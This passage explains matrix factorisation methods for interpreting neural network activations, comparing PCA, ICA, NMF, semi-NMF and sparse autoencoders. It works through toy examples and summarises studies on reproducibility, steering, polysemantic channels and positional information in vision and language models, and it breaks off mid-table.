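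In PCA, the curve channel has a weight of 2 in the first component and 0 in the contrast, so its activation has the same explanation at positions 1 and 3. NMF instead assigned it to the fur factor at one position and the wheel factor at the other. Both factorisations have zero error, so the table gives no reason to prefer either.

Centring would leave these two directions unchanged but reverse their order. The contrast would account for 5 of the remaining 6.5 units of squared variation, because (2, 1, 1) mostly describes the average position, which centring removes.

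### The rotation problem

Replacing H with HQ and W with Q⁻¹W leaves the product unchanged, as shown in the section on NMF. Without NMF's sign constraint, every invertible matrix Q gives another valid factorisation, so any two non-parallel vectors in the plane spanned by (2, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1) can reproduce the toy table.

PCA avoids this ambiguity by requiring the components to be at right angles and ordering them by how much variation they account for. These requirements are mathematically convenient, but a network's patterns need not satisfy them. The fur and wheel factors, for instance, are 60 degrees apart. If two components account for equal variation, even PCA has no unique answer, because rotating both together within their plane keeps them at right angles and leaves the variation each accounts for unchanged.

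PCA cannot distinguish between two pairs of coefficient columns in the toy example. The columns (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5, −1, −0.5) each have a sum of squares of 2.5, and their dot product is zero. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees produces (1.41, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.41, 0.71), which have the same two properties and are proportional to the coefficients that NMF found.

PCA depends only on squares and products of this kind. The rotated columns have more zeros and higher peaks than the original ones. One measure of this difference is the sum of the fourth powers of the entries, which is 2.125 for each original column and 4.25 for each rotated one.

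### Independent component analysis

ICA centres the table, rescales the PCA coefficients to equal variance (a step called whitening), and then chooses the rotation that makes their distributions as non-Gaussian as possible. The toy example skipped centring to keep the numbers comparable.

ICA works because a mixture of many unrelated patterns tends to follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, while the strength of a single pattern that is absent at most positions and strong at a few does not. If all the coefficients were Gaussian, the whitened data would look the same from every angle and ICA could not determine which rotation to choose.

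Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that researchers dismissed ICA for language models partly because the standard software works badly on them. A few tokens have extremely large activation vectors, and a few components can keep changing long after the rest have settled. Liu and Han scaled every activation vector to the same length before fitting. They also accepted a fit when at least 95% of the components had settled, and retried with fewer components when a layer failed this test. On one million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, the number of layers with an acceptable fit rose from 2 to 10 out of 12.

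They applied the method to the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. The ICA components were much less Gaussian than random directions. The factors of publicly available SAEs were also much less Gaussian than random directions, though more Gaussian than the ICA components, even though the SAEs were not trained for this property. This suggests that the two methods partly exploit the same structure. Many ICA components resembled SAE factors, but some did not match any single SAE factor well.

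Liu and Han also measured how much surrounding text a component needed to activate. Components in early layers mostly responded to individual tokens, while those in later layers needed more context. The less Gaussian components tended to need less context, which makes them easier to explain from a few examples. A search for non-Gaussian directions may therefore favour simple patterns over ones that depend on a long passage.

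On SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, ICA was competitive with public SAEs at sparse probing, which measures how well a few components predict a given concept. ICA was better than the SAEs at selectively disrupting one concept when a small or moderate number of components were changed. PCA did consistently worse than ICA at sparse probing, so choosing directions by variance worked less well than choosing them by the shape of the activation distribution.

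ICA also needs much less computing power. Liu and Han note that Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs, used more than 20% as much as training GPT-3 did. But ICA can find no more components than there are coordinates (768 in GPT-2 Small), which may be too few if the layer uses superposition. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a first look at a layer, to help decide where a larger dictionary is worth training.

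### Semi-NMF

ICA and PCA coefficients can be negative, so one component may stand for two opposite things. Semi-NMF avoids this by requiring the coefficients, but not the factors, to be non-negative. It can therefore represent the gated channel whose activation was 5.7 in one context and −5.7 in another. Suppose one channel is active only in the first context and another only in the second, so that the rows are (1, 0, 5.7) and (0, 1, −5.7). Semi-NMF can use these rows as its two factors, with the gated channel weighted positively in one and negatively in the other.

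The standard algorithm alternates between the two tables. With positions in rows, the updates are

W ← (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀA

H ← H × √[((AWᵀ)₊ + H(WWᵀ)₋) / ((AWᵀ)₋ + H(WWᵀ)₊)]

The update for W is ordinary least squares, with a small multiple of the identity matrix, λI, added to keep the calculation stable. In the update for H, the subscript + keeps the positive entries of a matrix and sets the rest to zero, while − keeps the absolute values of the negative entries and sets the rest to zero. The multiplication, division and square root apply entry by entry. The coefficients stay non-negative for the same reason as in Lee and Seung's rule. When A and W contain no negative numbers, the terms marked − are zero and the two rules differ only by the square root.

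Allowing negative weights lets more solutions fit the same data. The toy table had a unique NMF, apart from scale and order, but semi-NMF can also reproduce it with the factors (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, 1). Position 1 is then 2 × (0, 1, −1) + 2 × (1, 0, 1) = (2, 2, 0), and position 3 is 2 × (1, 0, 1). The coefficients are all non-negative, but the first factor is the same contrast that made PCA hard to read.

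Shafran and colleagues limited the number of channels in each factor. After each update, they kept the largest 1% of a factor's weights by absolute value and set the others to zero. For GPT-2 Small, which has narrower layers, they kept 5%, or about 150 channels. This makes each factor a small group of channels that a reader can list. The limit does not remove the ambiguity in the toy table, because (0, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 0) each use two channels.

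### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE instead limits the number of factors active at each position. It can therefore have more factors than channels (an overcomplete dictionary), which it needs to give every feature its own factor under superposition. Without a limit on the coefficients, a dictionary of this size would be useless because it could copy the table by making each channel a factor, as in the NMF example with k = 3.

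For an activation vector x, the SAEs that Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained compute

h = TopK(ReLU(E(x − b) + c))

x̂ = b + hW

The encoder consists of the matrix E and the constants b and c. It scores how well the vector x matches each factor, sets negative scores to zero and keeps only the largest few as the coefficients h. The decoder multiplies each factor, a row of W, by its coefficient and adds the results. Training adjusts E, W, b and c together to minimise the average squared difference between x and the reconstruction x̂. For GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 coordinates, Delisle and Tan used 3,072 factors and kept at most 64 per token.

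Other SAEs have no fixed limit and add a penalty to the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the coefficients)

This is an ℓ1 penalty. It grows with the magnitude of each coefficient, so the SAE uses a factor only when doing so reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active factors and a worse reconstruction.

Suppose three factors share two channels and point 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the encoder uses the same directions with no constants. If the input contains only the second factor at strength 2, the readings are −1, 2 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative readings to 0, which leaves the correct values of 0, 2 and 0. PCA and ICA could find at most two factors in these two channels.

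But when the first two factors occur together at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The SAE identifies the right factors but reconstructs them at half strength, because they overlap negatively. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this case but make the reconstruction in the previous case twice as strong as it should be. NMF and semi-NMF solve a separate fitting problem for each position, whereas an SAE has to use the same fast formula at every position. An SAE's error can therefore come from the encoder even when the dictionary contains the right factors.

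### Reconstruction with the same number of coefficients

Delisle and Tan compared SAEs with two versions of PCA, allowing each method 64 coefficients per token. Fixed PCA used the same 64 components for every token. Adaptive PCA chose the 64 components with the largest coefficients for each token. The SAE chose up to 64 factors from a dictionary with four times as many factors as there were coordinates.

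The comparison excludes the largest principal component because it dominates the residual stream of many language models. It dominates because of massive activations, which are extremely large values that occur in a few coordinates at a few tokens. The table gives the percentage of the remaining variance that each method failed to explain.

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
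| GPT-2 | 54.5% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.3% | 42.6% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 58.5% | 24.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74.5% | 63.9% | 28.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5% | 47.2% | 31.6% |

The SAE had the lowest error in all nine models tested. Choosing components separately for each token explains part of its advantage over fixed PCA. Adaptive PCA also does this but still left much more unexplained, so the rest must come from the SAE's dictionary, which is larger and whose directions need not be orthogonal. The comparison does not show which of these two differences matters more. It also counts only active coefficients, although the SAE stores four times as many directions as adaptive PCA.

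The error that remains is substantial, and the usual score can hide it. If the largest component accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

total unexplained share ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of everything else

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 99.89%, which leaves about 0.11% of the variance. On new text, Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 33% of this remainder unexplained, which is only 0.04% of the total variance. The SAEs therefore explained 99.96% of the total, but that figure is almost no guide to how well they captured the remainder.

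The part of the activations that the reconstructions miss affects the model's predictions. When Delisle and Tan replaced the activations with the reconstructions, perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model's predictions are, rose by about 8% in GPT-2 and about 12% in Qwen.

The error falls slowly as the SAE grows. In GPT-2, doubling the number of factors lowered the unexplained share from 14.9% to 13.1%, and doubling the number active per token lowered it to 11.3%. Delisle and Tan also tried a "bypass", which removes the largest component before training and adds it back to the output. This cut the unexplained share by a third in Qwen, to 21.8%, but by less than a twentieth in the other models.

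The problem is smaller in many public SAEs because their developers rescaled the activations before training. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, leaving out the largest component raised the unexplained share by only 2 to 5% in relative terms. Delisle and Tan also cite SAEBench's finding that better reconstruction did not reliably improve scores for interpretability or concept detection, so a smaller reconstruction error doesn't guarantee more useful factors.

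### Different dictionaries from different starting points

Training an SAE is not a convex problem, so two SAEs with different random starting values can learn different dictionaries from the same data. Delisle and Tan cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that only 30% of factors recurred in a second run on Llama-3-8B. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs shared about 44 to 68% of their factors. They counted a factor as shared if the other dictionary contained one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, a fairly loose match that allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

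In five of the ten models, Delisle and Tan found that the factors with the most effect on the model's predictions were less reproducible than randomly chosen ones. They ranked factors by how much the predictions worsened when they set each factor's coefficient to zero. Between about 44 and 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 in a random set of 50.

The cause is a version of the rotation problem. Suppose a token has an activation of 10 along the largest principal component, which points along (1, 0). One factor at (1, 0) can reproduce it with a coefficient of 10. Two factors at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reproduce it, each with a coefficient of about 8.3, because their vertical parts cancel. Both solutions have zero error and use far fewer factors than a limit of 64 allows. Each training run can arrive at a different set of such partial factors.

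The example also shows why these factors seem so important. Removing one of the pair leaves (5, −6.7), which is too small along the first axis and far from zero along the second, where the activation was zero before. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each factor that lay outside the largest component, and this caused 88 to 100% of the original damage, so the ranking had mostly measured the disrupted cancellation rather than the importance of a concept.

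Several changes make the top of the ranking more reproducible:

- Training with the bypass raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from between 4 and 39.5% to between 73 and 99.5% in the affected models.
- Excluding factors partly aligned with the largest component from the ranking, without retraining, gave between 77.5 and 96%.
- SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty instead of a fixed limit had shares of 95 to 100% from the start.

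The ℓ1 penalty helps because the coefficients total 16.7 for the pair of slanted factors but only 10 for the single aligned factor. Adding such a penalty to the fixed limit also worked in one set of GPT-2 runs, raising the top-50 share from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no change in the error. In another set with somewhat different training settings, the same penalty drove nearly all the coefficients to zero, so its strength evidently needs tuning.

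These corrections address the highest-ranked factors more than the dictionary as a whole. With the bypass, the share of all factors that recurred stayed roughly the same. The choice of loss made more difference. In a repeated comparison on eight models, 71 to 84% of factors recurred with an ℓ1 penalty and 47 to 67% with a fixed limit. Delisle and Tan also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the subspaces spanned by groups of factors mostly recurred even when the individual factors did not. A researcher who wants to rely on a particular factor can train a second SAE and check whether it appears there too.

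### Detecting and steering concepts

A factor that captures a concept should be active when the concept is present, and strengthening it (called steering) should push the model's output towards that concept. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a large benchmark that directly compares steering methods, including prompting, fine-tuning, SAEs and directions learned from labelled examples. Simple baselines outperformed SAEs on this benchmark.

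The benchmark used in this comparison fixes the concepts in advance, but SAEs and semi-NMF find their own, which may not be on the list. Shafran and colleagues therefore labelled each factor first and then tested it against its own label. They still found that SAEs steered less well than semi-NMF. The two papers' results are not fully independent, because Atticus Geiger co-wrote both and the second reuses the benchmark's scoring prompts.

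Shafran and colleagues fitted semi-NMF to the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small on 200 sentences that a language model had written to illustrate 20 concepts. They compared the factors with large public SAEs trained on the MLPs' outputs, and with small SAEs that they trained on the same 200 sentences, with 100 factors each.

In the detection test, a language model described what a factor's most active tokens had in common, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. Shafran and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the factor and the activations at each token, took the highest value in each sentence, and averaged these values within each set. The score was the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages. For example, averages of 0.3 and 0.1 would give log 3, or about 1.1, and a factor that did not distinguish the sets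 would score 0.

More than three-quarters of the semi-NMF factors scored above zero. Overall, they scored about as well as the public SAEs or better, and better than the small SAEs. Raising k from 100 towards 400 improved the scores in most layers but lowered them in one layer of Gemma.

For steering, Shafran and colleagues converted each factor into a direction in the residual stream by summing the vectors that the channels write, each multiplied by the channel's weight in the factor. They prompted Llama or Gemma with "I think that" and either added or subtracted the direction at one of seven strengths, since some factors suppress a concept. They generated eight continuations for each setting, or 112 texts per factor. A language model rated the texts from 0 to 2 for how strongly they expressed the concept and for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is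 low if either rating is low.

Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that averages the activations for 72 sentences containing a concept and subtracts the average for 72 neutral ones. Shafran and colleagues suggest that this average includes unrelated content from the sentences, particularly in early layers. Keeping the text fluent was harder with every method in early layers, where a change passes through the rest of the network.

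The ratings seem reasonably sound, because the language model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human scores on 50 examples. But each factor's score came from its best setting, so it measures what steering can achieve after a search rather than what a typical attempt would produce. In later layers, the labels came from the words that each direction promotes, which makes the steering test easier for every method.

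The comparison with SAEs also has limits. The public SAEs had to cover general text, and Shafran and colleagues tested 100 of their factors chosen at random, whereas the semi-NMF factors came from sentences written to express clear concepts. The small SAEs were trained on the same data as semi-NMF, but they had only 100 factors, far fewer than the number of channels. Shafran and colleagues report that training them was unstable, with many factors either active almost everywhere or never active. The results are good evidence that semi-NMF works with little data and few factors, but weaker evidence about dictionaries with thousands of factors, because Shafran and colleagues evaluated semi-NMF with at most 500.

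Some poor steering results may also come from choosing the wrong SAE factors. Delisle and Tan tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" by changing five of the 50 factors ranked most important. They counted a success only if changing the sentence's subject altered the verb and changing an unrelated noun did not. With the original ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded factors aligned with the largest component, it rose to 32% in Pythia, but only to 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen. In Gemma-2-2B, where the original ranking had already selected reproducible factors, the rate stayed near 65%.

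### Splitting, absorption and shared channels

SAE factors can also divide concepts in unexpected ways. A single factor in a smaller SAE often becomes several more specific ones in a larger SAE, which is called feature splitting. In a related problem called absorption, a general factor stays at zero in some cases where its label should apply, because a more specific factor is active instead.

The limit on active coefficients encourages an SAE to combine features into one factor, and to leave a more general factor inactive even where its feature is present. At position 1 of the toy table, (2, 2, 0), separate factors for curves and fur would each need a coefficient of 2, for a total of 4. A single factor of length 1 for furry curves, (0.71, 0.71, 0), needs one coefficient of about 2.8. The combined factor is therefore favoured whether the SAE limits the number of active coefficients or their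 total. If other positions contained curves on their own, the dictionary could also have a curve factor, but it would be inactive at position 1 even though a curve is present there.

In the NMF example, the same preference for combined factors separated the curve channel's two contexts. The combined factors are a useful description if later layers use furry curves and wheel curves differently, but they hide a channel with a single, stable meaning if later layers use the curve signal the same way wherever it occurs. The activations alone are not enough to determine which is true.

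Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom cite work by Bussmann and colleagues, who broke SAE factors down into smaller "meta-latents". A factor that appears to be a basic unit may therefore be a combination of others. Clarke and colleagues also cite evidence that some SAE factors belong together in inseparable groups of two or more dimensions. For instance, earlier work found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle. A method that gives each concept one direction has to divide the circle into separate pieces.

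Shafran and colleagues explain splitting more favourably, suggesting that the network itself may build specific concepts by adding channels to a shared group. They tested this by factorising the semi-NMF factors again with a smaller k, which merged specific factors into general ones, such as individual days into parts of the week. In Llama, the 50 words that a general factor promoted most included, on average, 46% of the top words promoted by the specific factors linked to it, compared with 5% for unrelated factors. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

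They conclude that the hierarchy comes from the network, not the method, but their test is too weak to show this. The repeated factorisation approximates each specific factor as a sum of general ones, so linked factors would have something in common even if the network had no hierarchy. A stronger comparison would use general factors obtained in the same way from shuffled activations.

A direct intervention on the channels in the weekday factors of GPT-2 Large gives better evidence. Shafran and colleagues identified the channels that all seven factors shared and those found in only one. They amplified each group and measured the change in the logits, the scores from which the model calculates the probability of each possible next token.

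| Channels amplified | Effect on the day itself | Effect on the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all seven days | +4.7 to +6.0 | +4.7 to +6.0 |
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

The shared channels promoted every day by a similar amount. The channels specific to one day promoted that day and usually suppressed the others, although Thursday's also promoted Wednesday slightly. Tuesday's channels worked mainly by suppressing the other days. Each shared channel appears in seven factors, but the shared group has much the same effect in all of them. Membership of several factors therefore does not by itself mean that a channel changes its role.

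## Why one channel plays different roles at different positions, and which roles a factorisation can separate

A channel can play different roles at different positions because unrelated inputs may activate it, the data or the architecture may treat some positions differently, or later layers may use the same activation in different ways. A factorisation of the activation matrix A can separate two roles only if the rows for the two positions differ. It merges the roles if the only difference is at a neighbouring position or in a later layer.

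### Unrelated inputs drive the same channel

Polysemantic channels are easy to find in the early layers of language models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for MLP channels that detect two-word phrases in Pythia, a family of open language models. They tested 21 phrases, such as "prime factors" and "social security", that mean something different from their separate words. Many channels distinguished a phrase almost perfectly from word pairs that contained only one of its words. But on a wider sample of text, the same channels responded to many different unrelated phrases. For example, one channel in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

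A short list of the strongest examples can hide this variety. In a search of ten billion tokens, 16 of that channel's 20 strongest examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who read only those 20 would probably conclude that the channel detects a German word stem.

The network can still use such channels by combining them. Suppose three channels each have an activation of 2 on "social security", and each also has an activation of 4 on an unrelated phrase that doesn't activate the other two. Each channel responds more strongly to its unrelated phrase, but the three activations add up to 6 on "social security" and only 4 on each of the other phrases. Gurnee and colleagues found three real channels that behave much like this, and the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample. A factor with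 equal weights on the three channels would express the same sum, so a factorisation can recover a phrase that no single channel identifies.

Two-word phrases are well suited to sharing a channel because only one can end at any given token, so no two phrases use the channel at the same position.

A channel in an image network can respond more strongly in one role than in another. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe each channel as a weighted sum of concepts, which they fit to its whole range of activations. One channel near the end of ResNet-50, an image classifier, responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so someone who looked only at its strongest examples would miss the response to dogs.

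### The data give positions different meanings

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player avoids enemies and saws to reach a coin. Researchers trained a convolutional network to play it from one frame at a time. A single frame does not show movement, so they painted the player's velocity into the top left corner as two grey squares. The left square showed the horizontal velocity, from black for full speed left to white for full speed right.

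They pooled the activations of one layer over a few thousand frames and factorised them with NMF. To interpret a factor, they first collected the screen patches where it was strongest. One factor responded strongly to coins. They then made the visualisation spatially aware by finding, for each grid position, the frame in which the factor was strongest there and displaying the matching patch. They limited how often they could reuse a frame to keep the examples varied. Together, the patches show what activates the factor in each part of the screen.

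The left half of the coin factor's map was mostly blank, because coins never appear in that half of the screen. But in the top left corner, the factor responded strongly to a white velocity square. A single list of the strongest examples could easily omit this response, since coins would fill the list if they produced larger activations. Choosing the strongest examples separately at each position avoids this problem, but it can still miss a second role at the same position. It also shows only what activates a factor, not how the network uses it.

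Sharing a detector in this way need not harm the network. A coin never appears in the corner, and the final fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, so they can treat a response in the corner as velocity and a response elsewhere as a coin.

This factor came from NMF, so factorising the activations had not separated the two roles. Most factors were close to single channels and therefore captured little about which channels were active together. A larger k might have separated coins from velocity, but only if other channels responded differently to the two.

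### Padding gives channels information about position

Channels in a convolutional network can respond to where a patch lies as well as what it contains, even though the network applies the same weights everywhere. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) found a surprising amount of information about absolute position in common image networks. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, traced it to zero padding, the border of zeros that lets a filter operate at the edge of the grid, and found that the networks did not encode position without padding.

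Zero padding can make the same channel mark the edge of an object in one place and the border of the picture in another. For example, a filter might subtract the value on its left from the value at its own position. Inside a plain area where every value is 5, it outputs 5 − 5 = 0. Where the area meets the left border of the picture, the value on the filter's left is a padded zero, so it outputs 5 − 0 = 5. It gives the same output at a real edge where values rise from 0 to 5.

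Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, searched for filters that specialise in the border. They compared each filter's activations along the top, bottom, left and right edges with those in the interior, using a statistic that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. An ordinary edge detector also responds to padding, so they then compared the border activations with only the most extreme interior ones. They classed a filter as padding-aware if it scored highly on both comparisons.

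They found 81 such filters in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet, or about 2% of the filters they examined. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the count in ResNet-50 from 81 to 193. In the examples they plotted, the distinctive response disappeared when they replaced the padded zeros with a reflection of the nearby values. One filter responded in the second row from the top, where its 3 by 3 window did not touch the padding, so an earlier layer must have passed on information about the padding.

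Replacing the zero padding for only the 81 filters in ResNet-50 reduced the total probability that the network gave to "drum" by 9% and increased the total for "cheetah" by 10%. Most other classes changed by less. The same change to 81 randomly chosen filters affected only a few classes. However, the border information seldom determined an individual prediction. Among the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most, only 67 received a different label.

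*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) reports that padding can also suppress activations in the areas it affects, causing a network to miss small objects there. If padding changes some channels more than others, identical patches of grass at the top and bottom of a picture can produce different rows, and NMF may then assign the patches to different factors.

Information about position can survive even when a network averages each channel over the whole grid. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) tested this with small photographs, each placed in one cell of an otherwise black grid. The network had to identify the cell from the channel averages alone, and it was right every time for grids of 9, 25 and 49 cells. A second version of the network shuffled the averages before the final layer. With zero padding, its accuracy at identifying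 the cell fell to 79%, 38% and 21% on the three grids. Its accuracy at recognising the object fell much less, from about 82% to between 70% and 74%.

The researchers trained this network to report position, so the result shows that channels can encode position. It doesn't show how much position information an ordinary classifier encodes. In networks that label every part of a street scene, they also found channels tied to particular regions, such as the left of the picture. By targeting these channels, they could worsen the labels in one region.

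### Position and context in transformers

Some channels in language models depend mainly on where a token occurs in the text. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for them in OPT, a family of models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. For each MLP channel, they calculated the mutual information between a token's position and whether the channel was active:

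I = the average, over every position p, of [f(p) log (f(p) / f) + (1 − f(p)) log ((1 − f(p)) / (1 − f))]

Here f(p) is the fraction of texts in which the channel is active at position p, and f is its average over all positions. If position makes no difference, f(p) equals f at every position and I is zero. A channel that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second has f = 0.5 and I = log 2, or about 0.69. Voita and colleagues called a channel positional if I was above 0.05.

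Some positional channels switched on and off over fixed ranges of positions, whether the text was an encyclopaedia article, mathematics or code. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such channels together covered all 2,048 positions, and none was redundant. Positional channels in the larger models followed broader patterns, such as being active only beyond a certain position, and none switched on and off repeatedly. Voita and colleagues trained a small model without any explicit signal of position, and it still developed positional channels.

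Other channels respond to the kind of text. In one of the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found a channel that responded to the word "return" in code written in Go, but not in other programming languages. Another channel responded to French text. Setting such a channel to zero made predictions worse in the relevant context and left other contexts nearly unaffected. Removing one channel raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The channels did not match these contexts exactly, since the French channel also responded to French names in other languages and many of the code channels stayed inactive in comments.

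A positional or context channel may have the same role wherever it is active. It matters here because it makes rows differ. The word "return" has a different activation vector in Go than in Python, so later layers can process it differently, and so can a factorisation.

An SAE can learn separate factors for position. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained one with 32,000 factors on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images. DINOv2 represents an image with 256 tokens for its patches and five extra tokens for information about the whole image. Most factors occurred at a wide range of positions, but three were active throughout the data and marked whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Hundreds of others appeared only on the extra tokens called registers, where they responded to properties of the whole scene, such as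 lighting or motion blur.

### Later layers use the same activation differently

A channel can detect the same thing with the same strength at two positions and still affect the output differently. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes

ReLU(a − n)

where a is one channel's activation at a position and n is another channel's activation in the cell to the right. At two positions a is 2, but n is 0 beside the first and 3 beside the second.

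| Position | a | n | Output | Gradient for a | Attribution of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At position 1, the output rises one-for-one with a, so the attribution is 2. At position 2, a − n is −1, so a small change in a leaves the output at zero and the attribution is zero. These attributions match the effect of setting a to zero, which lowers the output from 2 to 0 at position 1 and changes nothing at position 2.

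A channel's role can also reverse between positions. Suppose a second unit computes ReLU(n − a), and the network's score is the sum of both units' outputs at both positions. Each position then contributes |a − n| to the score. At position 1, this is 2, and raising a increases it, so the attribution of a is still 2. At position 2, it is 1, and raising a reduces it because a is below n, so the gradient is −1 and the attribution is −2.

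A channel's role can also vary because later layers use positions differently. The fully connected layers in the CoinRun network can give the same activation a different weight at each position. In a transformer, later tokens may draw heavily on one token's vector and hardly at all on another's. Zhang and colleagues preferred the layer just before a classifier averages its activations over the grid. A channel's role cannot vary by position there, because every position has the same influence on a class score.

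### What the rows of the table can separate

When two unrelated inputs activate the same channel, they often activate different sets of other channels too. NMF can then include the shared channel in several factors, as it did with the curve channel in the table of curves, fur and wheels. Information about position helps in the same way if it appears as an activation, for example in a padding-aware channel. To separate the two contexts, NMF also needs enough factors, which the user sets, and data in which the contexts occur separately often enough.

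The activations in the ReLU example form this table:

| Position | Channel a | Channel n |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cell to the right of position 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cell to the right of position 2 | 0 | 3 |

Positions 1 and 2 have identical rows. The activation of 3 that changes the effect of a is in another row, and the numbers do not record which cells are neighbours.

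Collins and colleagues call such a table a "bag of features" because reordering its rows does not affect the factorisation. The squared error is a sum over all the cells, so reordering the rows of A and H together changes only the order of addition. If the two right-hand cells swapped places in the picture, the attributions at positions 1 and 2 would swap too, but the factors and the coefficients at those positions would stay the same.

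It is also possible to prove that identical rows must have identical coefficients, provided the factors are linearly independent, which means that no factor is a weighted sum of the others. Let x be a row that occurs at two positions, and keep the factors W fixed. The best coefficients h for x minimise ‖x − hW‖², an expression that involves no other row. Now suppose that two different sets of coefficients, h₁ and h₂, both achieve the minimum. Their average, m = (h₁ + h₂)/2, has the error

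‖x − mW‖² = ½‖x − h₁W‖² + ½‖x − h₂W‖² − ¼‖(h₁ − h₂)W‖²

The first two terms on the right add up to the minimum error. Because the factors are linearly independent, (h₁ − h₂)W is not zero, so the last term makes the error of the average smaller than the minimum, which is impossible. Only one set of coefficients can therefore achieve the minimum. The average of two sets of non-negative coefficients is also non-negative, so the proof covers NMF and semi-NMF as well as PCA.

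In the example, the factors (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce the table exactly and give positions 1 and 2 the same coefficients, (2, 0). No choice of independent factors can give these positions different coefficients, although the attribution of a is 2 at position 1 and 0 at position 2.

If the factors are not linearly independent, identical rows can have different coefficients. With the factors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), for instance, the coefficients (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) both reproduce the row (2, 2) exactly. An algorithm might reach one solution at one position and the other elsewhere because of its starting values. The difference carries no information about the neighbouring cells, because the error for a row does not depend on them.

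A factorisation can distinguish similar rows only to a limited extent, because with W fixed, the best reconstructions of two rows are never further apart than the rows themselves. If one row is double another, NMF uses the same factors for both and doubles the coefficients for the larger row, so two roles that differ only in overall strength share their factors. The snow and dog roles of the ResNet-50 channel are probably separable, but only because snow and dogs are likely to activate different channels elsewhere in the layer.

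An SAE that processes one vector at a time has the same limit. It calculates the coefficients from the vector by a fixed formula, so identical vectors produce identical coefficients however large the dictionary is, and the proof's condition about independent factors is unnecessary. (Some SAEs choose the largest coefficients across a whole batch of tokens. Their cut-off then depends on the other tokens in the batch, but not on which of them are neighbours.)

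### When context is already in the vector

One objection is that exactly identical rows are rare. Attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, and each convolutional layer with a filter wider than one cell combines neighbouring positions. The activations at one position can therefore contain a lot of information about the rest of the input.

For several classes of image in DINOv2, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important SAE factors was active around the animal but not on it. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. The factors disappeared when the animal was masked out, so the vector for a patch of background contained evidence that there was an animal elsewhere in the picture. A factorisation can use this evidence to separate two patches of background that look the same.

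Whether this makes the method work depends partly on when information about the context enters the vector. In the ReLU example, the network first compares a with n in the layer after the one in the table, so the table's layer need not contain any information about n at position 1 or 2. Factorising a later layer might reveal the comparison, but the result would describe that layer's channels, not the original ones.

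In language models that read from left to right, a factorisation of the activations sometimes cannot separate a channel's roles. Each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the vectors for "bat" in "The bat flew away" and "The bat was made of ash" are identical at every layer. Later tokens may use the same channel differently in the two sentences, so its attributions at "bat" can differ, but no factorisation of the activations at "bat" can reflect this difference. DINOv2 does not have this restriction, since every patch can receive information from every other patch.

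Even when the context is present, the factorisation need not split the channel. Suppose an earlier attention step had copied half of n into a third channel, so that the rows for positions 1 and 2 were (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 1.5). Two factors can reproduce them in either of these ways:

| Factors | Coefficients at position 1 | Coefficients at position 2 |
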